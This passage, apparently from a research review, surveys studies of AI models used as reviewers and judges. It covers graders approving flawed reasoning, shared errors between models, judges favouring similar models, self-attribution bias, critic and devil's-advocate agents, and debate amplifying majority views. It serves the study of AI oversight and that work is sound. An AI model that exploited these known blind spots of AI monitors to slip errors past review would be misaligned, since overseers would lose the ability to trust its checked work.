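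### Approving bad reasoning because the answer is right

A reviewer can also anchor on its own verdict. If it solves the problem first and its answer matches the one under review, it may then be biased towards judging the reasoning sound. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested for this with mathematics solutions that had the right answer but flawed reasoning. They created the flaws by removing a necessary fact from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the argument with a circular one.

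Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. A model passed if it gave a flawed solution less than 3. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems itself. The models also graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. When only the reasoning was wrong, o1 passed on 25% of the solutions, GPT-5 on 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, on 83%. Sun and colleagues call this difference between solving and grading the "production-evaluation gap".

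In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution contained no calculation and justified its answer of 20 trucks with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. The model credited the student with reasoning equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60, which does not appear in the solution, and dismissed the invented principle as unnecessary wording.

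The researchers also tested 195 adults, who solved 81% of the problems and noticed 75% of the flawed solutions. The gap was only six percentage points, though people were worse than most models at solving the problems. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because their results included harder problems, while people saw only grade-school ones. Both people and models did badly when the flaw was a missing step. Whether a missing step counts as a flaw is partly a matter of convention, although the instructions classed it as one.

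To see why the graders failed, Sun and colleagues had another model classify the graders' written reasoning. The graders often solved the problem themselves and then either overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it. The model's classifications matched the researchers' own in only 74% of the cases they checked. The graders' written reasoning also may not reflect what led to their verdicts.

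They therefore intervened directly in four open models. While a model processed a flawed solution that it had previously approved, they replaced its internal representation of the right answer with that of an answer one higher. Depending on the model, this led to rejection in 52% to 86% of cases. The answer evidently affected the verdict, but a changed verdict doesn't by itself show that the model had noticed the original flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected anyway. The models' written reasoning also became more critical of the flawed steps, which suggests that they sometimes noticed the flaw.

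In ordinary work, a right answer is also good evidence of sound reasoning, so a reviewer might sensibly look harder at a solution whose answer seems wrong. If only the final answer matters, approving a right answer reached by bad reasoning does no immediate harm. All nine models caught at least 97% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, but these were problems the models could solve. If a reviewer makes the same mistake as the first model, it will reach the same wrong answer, and the same habit will lead it to approve both the answer and the reasoning.

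### How often models make the same mistake

The messaging data contain an example of such a shared mistake. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the small Llama model in 66% of the 222 cases that Llama got wrong, even when it could not see the earlier labels, so those labels cannot explain the agreement. Among the cases both models got wrong, they gave the same label 84% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if GPT-4.1 had chosen at random between the two wrong categories.

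*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the same thing on a much larger scale, using how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. In one collection, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions that each had three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

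Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are usually more tempting than others. Two people who have never met may both wrongly say that the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. An error in the answer key also makes two models seem to share a mistake when both give the right answer. The excess agreement therefore does not prove that the models share a flaw from training. But a reviewer will miss a mistake it shares, whatever the cause.

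Choosing a reviewer from another company helps somewhat. In the first collection, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for accuracy. In the second, sharing a company added about seven points, and sharing a basic design added about eight. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

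Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Rating résumés is closer to a real decision than answering an exam question is, but it has no certain answer, so a mistake in a human rating would look like an error shared by every model.

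### Correcting for chance

Agreement between two models means little unless we know how accurate they are, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency. It counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, and compares this with the agreement we would expect if their errors were independent:

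error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each model is right 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree in this sense on 91% of questions, the result is

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A value of 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means the models are always right and wrong on the same questions.

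Suppose the first model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer with the same accuracy and independent errors would get ten of those 100 wrong too, so it could catch at most 90. With an error consistency of 0.5 instead, the reviewer would get 55 of the 100 wrong and could catch at most 45. It would also disagree with 45 of the first model's right decisions, so whoever makes the final decision would have to work out which model was right in each of the 90 disagreements.

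Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. It also ignores how confident they are. Goel and colleagues therefore developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The total is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. The average of these totals over all questions is the observed agreement.

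For questions with four options, chance agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / 3

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. If both averages are 0.6, chance agreement is about 0.41. An observed agreement of 0.60 would then give a CAPA of (0.60 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.32. The division by three assumes that the wrong options are equally tempting, so CAPA, like Kim and colleagues' measure, may count ordinary traps as similarity between models.

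Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so we can't tell from this result how similar today's leading models are. If the trend has continued, a more capable reviewer will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes that the model it reviews also makes.

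These measurements show that models share mistakes, which is not quite the same as sharing a bias. None of them involved an anchor or a planted hypothesis. The closest evidence on shared bias is that prior scores lowered the ratings given by judges from several companies, although by very different amounts.

### Judges that favour similar models

If a judge makes the same mistakes as a model, it should overrate that model. Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to difficult questions were correct. They measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge approved more answers from models more similar to it.

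The judge Qwen2.5-72B, for example, approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The judge therefore approved the less accurate model's answers more often, and it probably approved many wrong answers from both.

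Models similar to a judge might get better ratings from it just because they are more accurate. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation between similarity and ratings, but it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges. The evidence is still only correlational because nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its capability.

Kim and colleagues used each judge model's own multiple-choice answers as the key for grading all the other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of most weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong. A reviewer of this kind would overturn some of a stronger model's correct decisions.

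### Whether models trust their own answers more

Developers often have a model review its own work, so the reviewer has the same training as the first model. The reviewer may also treat the answer as its own. Each turn in a chatbot conversation is marked as the user's or the model's, and researchers can put the same answer in either kind of turn.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions. They presented each of the four options separately as the answer, so most of the answers were wrong, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn, depending on how they asked about confidence. Across individual models and ways of asking, the increase ranged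 from less than 2 points to 46.

In this experiment, the researchers chose the models' earlier answers, and the models' extra confidence in those answers made their estimates less accurate. Extra confidence might be sensible if a model had chosen the answer itself, because it would presumably have had reasons for its choice. Showing a model its own answer as though it came from the user reduced the overconfidence, but would not stop the model from making the same mistake again.

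Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar effect when models rated software repairs. Models tended to rate the same repair higher when it appeared in their own turn, especially when the repair did not work, so their ratings were worse at separating working repairs from failed ones. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the effect. It was strongest when the model had written the repair itself, so tests with code from other sources may make a self-reviewing model look more reliable than it is.

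Simply telling a model that it had written the repair did not produce the effect. Similarly, in Xiao and Yu's experiment with search agents, describing a record of failed searches as the model's own work rather than a previous assistant's made no reliable difference. In these cases, the text's position in the conversation seems to matter more than a statement about who wrote it.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more easily persuaded by an argument when told that they had written it. Seven models answered a question correctly, then saw an argument for a wrong answer. They abandoned their correct answers 48.7% of the time when the argument had no stated author, and 55.7% of the time when the prompt said that the model itself had produced it in an earlier session. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 23% to 30%. The researchers had turned off extended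 reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that think before answering. But they suggest that a reviewer's trust in its own work can also make it reverse a correct decision, if its context contains an earlier mistake attributed to it.

The effect on confidence may not grow over a longer conversation. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) had three newer models build repeatedly on their own earlier answers to 150 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident, GPT-5.2 became slightly more confident on open-ended questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no reliable change.

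## Experiments with reviewers told to disagree

A reviewer that doesn't share the first model's bias still has to detect what is wrong with a biased decision. Developers often try to ensure this by telling the reviewer to disagree. This may well produce more objections, but they help only if enough of them are valid.

### A devil's advocate among simulated doctors

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers used 15 published case reports whose authors attributed a wrong diagnosis to cognitive bias, plus one unpublished case that the model could not have seen in training. For each case, they gave the model only the information available up to the original misdiagnosis.

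GPT-4 played every role in a medical team. One junior doctor gave an initial diagnosis, and a second acted as devil's advocate, looking for inconsistencies and suggesting alternatives to counter anchoring and confirmation bias. After the discussion, the first doctor named the most likely diagnosis and one alternative, and a recorder summarised the findings. Two versions of the team had a fourth member, either a specialist or a senior doctor who pointed out cognitive biases. Each team discussed each case five times.

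| Team | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Two junior doctors and recorder | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| The same with a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| The same with a senior doctor | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |

The comparison behind these large gains favors the discussion, because the first doctor had one chance to be right beforehand and two afterwards. Ke and colleagues had also told this agent to make swift assumptions, which may help explain why it was never right at first. Human doctors who read the same cases put the correct diagnosis first 27% of the time.

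The experiment had no control in which a single model reconsidered the case with the same amount of computation and also named two diagnoses. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from having several agents and how much from a second attempt. All three teams included the devil's advocate, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect either.

The experiment also had no matched version of each case without the misleading information, so it cannot show that the bias effect shrank. Because every initial diagnosis was wrong, the discussion could not replace a correct one with an error, and a devil's advocate could have objected to every diagnosis without lowering accuracy.

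### Disagreement without evidence

Some models given an adversarial role don't oppose anything. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six agents debated and voted on the provisions of a constitution, and one of them, the "Hegemon", was assigned to be the adversary. The Hegemon voted against provisions 94% of the time when one company's model played the role, but never when a Mistral model did.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) separated the instruction to disagree from the evidence for disagreeing. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of these the shared answer was wrong. They then had the model answer these questions again under several conditions, and counted a change whenever the majority no longer chose the original answer.

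A devil's advocate instruction alone changed none of the 746 answers. When the researchers also supplied documents retrieved to contradict the original answer, the model changed 14% of the wrong answers. With the same documents and a neutral instruction, it changed 12% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones, so nearly all of the effect came from the documents. The devil's advocate instruction allowed the model to change its answer but didn't require it to, and a more forceful one might have had more effect.

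Even with the documents, adopting the new answers would have made the system worse. Under the neutral instruction, the model abandoned 12 wrong answers and about 23 right ones. To break even, the rate at which it corrected wrong answers would have had to be about 6.5 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones, but the actual ratio was at most 3.3. Wang and colleagues instead treat a changed answer as a warning that a doctor should look at the question. Objections may still help identify which decisions need checking when they are too unreliable to overturn them.

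Models also differ in how easily they change their answers. When given contrary documents, Llama-3.1-8B changed up to 54% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28% of its right ones.

### A critic for code reviews

In the medical experiments, it is hard to see what the critic contributed. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, describe a more structured procedure for computer code:

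1. A main agent writes the code.
2. A reviewer looks for bugs, then approves the code or asks for changes.
3. A critic reads the code and the review, and checks whether the reported bugs are real and whether the reviewer missed any. It then agrees or disagrees with the review.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer replies with a revised review. The two can continue for up to five rounds, and nobody edits the code during this exchange.
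5. The main agent revises the code, and the review starts again. The process ends when the reviewer approves a version at first sight and the critic immediately agrees.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role. Qiu and Gill compared the procedure with simpler ones on 105 programming problems, using hidden tests to check whether the code worked. They also had the reviewing agents comment on 100 real code changes, and used another model to compare these comments with those of human reviewers.

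| Method | Agents | Programming problems solved | Agreement with human reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | Not tested |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 0.503 |
| Three reviewers and a meta-reviewer | 5 | 82% | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic who must cite evidence | 3 | Not tested | 0.533 |

With a critic, the main agent solved about ten more problems than with one ordinary reviewer. But it could revise its code repeatedly with the critic and only once after an ordinary review, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gain. Chance may also matter. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the same model wrote tests for the same program several times, and its tests caught 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 planted faults before any critic reviewed them. Differences between methods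 are hard to interpret without repeated runs.

On the real code changes, the original version of the procedure did worst. The F1 score combines two shares: how many of the human reviewers' comments the agents also made, and how many of the agents' comments matched a human one. A score of 0.5 could mean that both shares are one half, or that the agents made every human comment but also made two unmatched comments for each match. So we can't tell from the scores alone how many real bugs a method found or how many false alarms it raised. An unmatched comment may also describe a real bug that the human reviewers missed.

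Qiu and Gill examined two of the failures. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug and a few tentative concerns, and the critic endorsed them all and added another speculative bug. The scoring model judged three of the resulting five comments to be fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the code and the critic correctly objected. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, and the critic withdrew its objection.

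Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions so that the critic had to say whether it had code that contradicted the review or only a doubt, and the reviewer had to answer a doubt by citing code that confirmed or refuted the reported bug. This raised the score from 0.457 to 0.533. However, they tested the new instructions on the same 100 code changes that had exposed the failures, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The new score is also only 0.03 higher than that of two ordinary reviewers.

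A third test used 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. The original procedure fixed 75.2% of them, compared with 71.6% without review, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. The net gain was 18 problems, but the result doesn't show how many failed repairs the review corrected and how many working ones it broke. Qiu and Gill did not include one or two ordinary reviewers in this test.

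The examples show that review could help or hurt the main agent. In one problem, the critic noticed that the reviewer had overlooked the underlying cause, and the main agent produced the only repair that passed the tests. In another, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, which was outside the scope of the problem. The critic didn't object, and the main agent made unnecessary changes that caused its repair to fail. Without review, it had solved the problem with a shorter repair.

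### Objections that leave the first choice alone

A critic can improve the details of a decision without affecting the choice most exposed to anchoring. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose a research question from several candidates, and a critic then raised 21 to 26 points in each run. The agents adopted most of these points, and in one run they switched to measuring false alarms and missed events on held-out data. But the criticism never led them to choose a different question. This shows that the number of objections a system accepts is a poor measure of how open it is to changing its mind. It doesn't prove that the agents were anchored on their first choice, which may have been the best one.

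The model that decides which objections matter can also be biased. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares an AI meta-reviewer with expert scientists who assessed reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. When several reviewers raised similar concerns about replication in one paper, the AI rated all of them significant, with almost the same reasoning each time, while the experts consistently rated them only marginally significant. The AI's judgment of the first concern apparently carried over to the others. More reviewers could make this worse by repeating a minor objection that the AI already overrates.

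### A lawyer for the defence

Developers often know which way anchoring or confirmation bias will push a system, such as towards an earlier diagnosis, so they can tell a reviewer to argue the other way. Jeong and Lee (2026) did this for criminal verdicts in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. Court documents usually describe the facts from the prosecution's point of view, and models that read them tend to convict innocent defendants too often.

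In Jeong and Lee's procedure, a model acting as judge decides whether the defendant's act meets the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. At each step, the same model argues for acquittal as defence lawyer, and the judge then decides again. Jeong and Lee tested Qwen-2.5-7B with the lawyer removed or replaced, using a dataset with artificially created innocent cases. They also added the lawyer to a model that other researchers had trained on such cases.

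| Set-up | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a lawyer | 38.8% | 2.0% |
| Judge with an ordinary critic | 56.4% | 2.0% |
| Judge with a defence lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| Specially trained model | 47.6% | 2.4% |
| Specially trained model with a defence lawyer | 0.4% | 99.6% |

For 100 innocent and 100 guilty defendants, the lawyer would prevent about 16 wrongful convictions and cause about 20 wrongful acquittals. The judge became more reluctant to convict, but no better at telling the innocent from the guilty. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that shifts the decision boundary. They consider this worthwhile because a false conviction is irreversible, which is a reasonable argument for criminal trials.

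The specially trained model convicted almost half of the innocent defendants when no lawyer argued for them, but acquitted nearly everyone when one did. A judge biased towards guilt can therefore also overreact to a defence.

The results were better for Qwen on 3,412 real South Korean judgments. Compared with a simpler procedure without a lawyer, the share of innocent defendants convicted fell from 84% to 17%, while the share of guilty defendants acquitted rose from 10% to 31%. Overall, the judge became much better at telling the two groups apart. But with Llama-3.1-8B the share of innocent defendants convicted rose from 37% to 46%, and with GPT-4.1-mini it barely changed. The effect of a defence lawyer evidently depends on the model responding to it.

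Experienced criminal investigators gave the lawyer's arguments in 50 cases an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, and 4.9 for sticking to the facts provided, so the objections were mostly not invented. But an objection can be wrong even if every statement in it is true. A lawyer can make a relevant, well-grounded argument for a guilty defendant, and the judge may give it too much weight.

### Strict judges and lower scores

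In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how critical roles affect scores. Six models rated 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the results with human raters' scores. A single neutral judge provided the baseline. In the main debate, a strict judge and a lenient judge scored the same text, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their own scores over four further rounds. The final score was the average of the two.

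For essays, Song and colleagues told the strict judge to assume that the text had flaws and to give high scores only if there was clear evidence to the contrary. They also tested each role alone, a debate between two neutral judges, and a debate in which the strict and lenient judges could read each other's reasons but not their scores.

| Set-up | Essays: average score | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: average score | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation |
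|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
| Single neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 3.94 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 4.23 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 3.96 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 3.83 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
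| Strict and lenient judges, scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 3.67 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The error is the typical distance from the human scores, with large misses counting more. The rank correlation is 1 if the judge ranks the texts as people do, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. On average, the single judge came closest to the human ranking on both tasks, and only the lenient judge had a smaller error.

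In the strict role, the judge mostly lowered all the essay scores, by about 0.6 points, and hardly changed their order. If it had found serious flaws that people care about, it should have ranked the essays better.

Debate between the strict and lenient judges produced average scores closer to the strict judge's. If the two had influenced each other equally, the average essay score should have been about 3.15, halfway between their scores when they worked alone, but it was 2.90. On summaries, the average was 3.83, below the midpoint of 3.95.

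Song and colleagues describe the lenient role's effect as about a tenth of the strict role's, but they measured both effects against the average human score. Compared with the single neutral judge, the lenient role raised summary scores by 0.29 points and the strict role lowered them by 0.26. The neutral judge's prompt for summaries already asked for a "strict and consistent evaluator", so the strict role may have had less room to lower the scores. On essays, the strict role had by far the larger effect.

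Two neutral judges debating made only slightly larger errors than a single judge, so most of the added error came from the assigned roles rather than the debate itself. Results varied between models. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, agreed better with people after a neutral debate than when it judged alone.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the judges anchored on each other's scores by hiding those scores. If anchoring were the main problem, this should have helped, but the two judges ended further apart and their average error increased. The judges may still have anchored on visible scores, but this would have helped if it raised the strict judge's scores.

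### When harshness looks like a remedy

Lowering every score will look like a remedy if the original scores were too high. Suppose a judge gives an average score of 3.5 to essays that deserve a 3. A strict reviewer that takes half a point off every score will correct the average, even if it doesn't read the essays.

Suppose the judge was also anchored on earlier scores, and gave 3.8 after a high score and 3.2 after a low one. The strict reviewer lowers these to 3.3 and 2.7. The average is now correct, but the anchor still causes a difference of 0.6 points. The same reviewer would make the average worse for a judge that was already too harsh.

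In Song and colleagues' experiment, the neutral judges already scored below the human raters, so the strict role increased their errors. The lenient role reduced the error by bringing scores closer to the high human averages, although the rankings got worse. If the neutral judges had been too generous, the strict role might have looked like the remedy.

The same problem affects tests of reviewers that look for unsafe code or missed diagnoses. If an experiment included only vulnerable files wrongly described as safe, a reviewer that flagged nearly every file, as GPT-4o-mini did under the neutral prompt, would appear to remove almost all of the bias. To detect such indiscriminate flagging, researchers need to include cases where the earlier verdict was right and cases where it was wrong in the opposite direction.

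### The missing comparison

A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that plants an anchor or a wrong hypothesis and varies only whether an opposing reviewer is present. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

Some studies come close to testing reviewers told to disagree. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that presuppose either a fact or a common misconception, and compares a single model with a debate among four agents, but no agent is assigned to oppose the others. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) adds a critic designed to be free of position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, but the critic is not told to disagree.

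Xiao and Yu planted wrong hypotheses and told search agents to look for evidence against them, but did not give this job to a second agent. Adding one to their experiment would come close to the missing test. The experiment would need trials with a wrong hypothesis, a correct hypothesis and no hypothesis, and would compare the reviewer setup with a single agent given the counter-evidence instruction and the same computing budget. For some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, that instruction alone restored nearly all the lost accuracy, which would leave a reviewer little to improve.

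## Whether debate moves agents and human judges towards the right answer

A reviewer's valid objections help only if the decider gives them more weight than invalid ones. On short logic problems, people responded far more to sound arguments than to unsound ones. Researchers have studied how language models respond to each other's arguments mainly through multi-agent debate, in which several agents see each other's answers and arguments and may revise their own. Usually no agent has to oppose the others, so most of these experiments show how agents handle disagreement that arises on its own.

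### One round of debate

Du and colleagues introduced the debate procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several agents, often copies of the same model, first answer a question separately. In each round of debate, every agent receives the others' latest answers and reasoning, then answers again. After the last round, the most common answer usually becomes the group's answer.

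That final vote can make the group more accurate even if no agent ever changes its mind. Suppose five agents choose between two answers, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The group would therefore be right 68% of the time without any debate. Researchers have to compare the vote after the debate with a vote on the first answers to measure what the debate adds.

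Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. Each group consisted of five copies of the same small model, and every agent saw all the others' answers.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B: average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
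| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For both models, the vote without debate did best, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. Most of Qwen's loss came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time without debate and 76% after two rounds. With arithmetic excluded, Qwen's average was almost the same without debate (73.2%) as after two rounds (73.4%), while Llama's was still about 2.5 points higher without debate.

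Debate had a small advantage on some subjects. When the Qwen agents took on different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, they answered 84.2% of the medical questions correctly after two rounds of debate and 82.4% with a vote alone. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other on both sets of questions. These are all older models, and newer ones may be better at judging each other's arguments.

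### Why debate might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer.

For example, an agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one has a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then sees the answer of another agent, which is also right 60% of the time. If that answer is right, the weights become 4 and 2, and the first agent's chance of being right rises to 67%. If it is wrong, the weights become 3 and 3, and the chance falls to 50%. The average is the same as before:

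0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same in every round if the agents whose answers it sees are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Individual debates can still move agents towards or away from the right answer.

The agents in this model count answers and ignore arguments, so a right answer with a clear proof adds one to the weight, and so does a wrong answer with a poor argument. The theorem therefore assumes that valid arguments have no special influence, and can't show that real agents behave this way. If the right answer in the example came with a convincing argument and added two to the weight instead of one, the average chance of being right would rise from 60% to about 63%.

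Measurements suggest that the assumption is roughly correct for these small models. The average accuracy of the five agents, before any vote, stayed nearly flat from round to round, so the agents must have corrected wrong answers about as often as they abandoned right ones.

Choi and colleagues then stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right. The Qwen group's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. This method requires knowing the right answer and also makes lucky guesses permanent, so 83% overstates what better judgement could achieve. A practical version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority's, reached 75%, which was better than ordinary debate but still slightly worse than voting without debate.

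### Amplifying what most agents already believe

A vote helps only if the agents give the right answer more often than any other. Suppose an anchor in the question lowers each agent's chance of being right from 60% to 40%. With five agents and two possible answers, the chance that the majority is right falls from 68% to 32%. The anchor therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points for a single agent and 37 points for the group, even though the agents haven't influenced each other. Voting corrects random errors, but it makes an error shared by most agents more likely to prevail.

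Debate can have the same effect on the agents' individual answers. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025; first presented as *When Debate Fails*) tested this with Fibonacci Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects and each may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. The best move can be calculated, so the researchers could tell whether a popular move was also right.

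They sampled each model's choice 20 times to see how often it preferred each move, then ran three rounds of debate. Every move that a model initially chose more than half the time became more common after the debate, whether it was right or wrong. Oh and colleagues describe the change with a formula for two agents:

new share = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*p*₀

Here *p* is the current probability of choosing a move, and *p*₀ is its probability before the debate. The first term is the chance that both agents already choose the move. The second is the chance that they disagree and then settle on it. When they disagree, their chance of settling on the move depends only on *p*₀, not on the quality of the arguments.

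If a move starts at 60%, the formula gives 65% after one round and 74% after three. A move that starts at 40% falls to 26% after three rounds. The first-round result is exactly the chance that at least two of three independent answers would favour the move, so on this account the debate has the same effect as a small vote.

The formula fitted the observed changes with an average error of −2.5%, though overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in that average. The test also used only one game, in which every copy of a model may choose the same wrong move for the same reason, leaving debate little chance to correct it. On easier problems, where most agents start out right, the same process would improve their answers.

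In Choi and colleagues' model, the average belief stays the same, while in Oh and colleagues' formula it moves towards the majority. The two accounts agree that the strength of the arguments doesn't matter, but they differ on how strongly agents conform. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from physics to predict when conformity will turn a slight preference into a consensus. Without any built-in preference for one option, a simplified version is

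new lean = tanh(*k* × old lean)

The lean is 0 if the agents are evenly split and 1 or −1 if they all choose the same option. The function tanh keeps it between those limits. The number *k* is larger if agents conform more or see more of their peers, and smaller if their answers are more random.

Suppose 55% of agents initially choose one option, a lean of 0.1. If *k* is 2, that share grows to 97% after five rounds. If *k* is 0.5, it falls to 52.5% after the first round and continues towards an even split. The shift between these two outcomes occurs around a *k* of 1, though it is gradual in small groups. When *k* is above 1, even a weak shared preference can lead to near-unanimity.

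Okawa varied the temperature, which controls how often a model chooses less likely words. In one experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended share portfolios over seven rounds. In another, six copies of an older GPT model judged pairs of answers, one of which the same model had written. At low temperatures, the copies' preference for American shares, or for their own model's answers, became a consensus within one or two rounds, and they performed worse than at moderate temperatures.

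A portfolio with many American shares isn't necessarily biased, since American companies make up a large part of the world's stock market. Okawa therefore also ran simpler experiments in which agents made choices with no right answer, such as between the symbols O and I. The agents saw only each other's choices, without any arguments, so the results are good evidence of conformity but can't show whether a valid argument would have overcome it.

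Groups of different models reached a weaker consensus than groups of identical ones, so mixing models reduced the amplification but did not eliminate it. In groups of three, as Okawa varied how strongly the agents favoured one symbol, the final lean ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 for identical agents and from −0.5 to 0.2 for mixed groups.

### Debates that start from a false premise or a planted verdict

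*Debate or Vote* used questions with no planted bias. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* comes closer to testing confirmation bias, because some of its questions presuppose a misconception. On questions about common false beliefs, such wording lowered a single agent's accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

The researchers also counted how often a model was right under all three wordings. Debate lowered this share from 30% to 12% for Mistral, from 21% to 0.2% for Phi and from 4% to 2% for Llama. The researchers suggest that agents with the same bias reinforce it when they discuss the question. The measure is strict, though, because one wrong answer out of three counts as a failure. The share would also fall if debate made the answers less stable without giving the false premise more influence.

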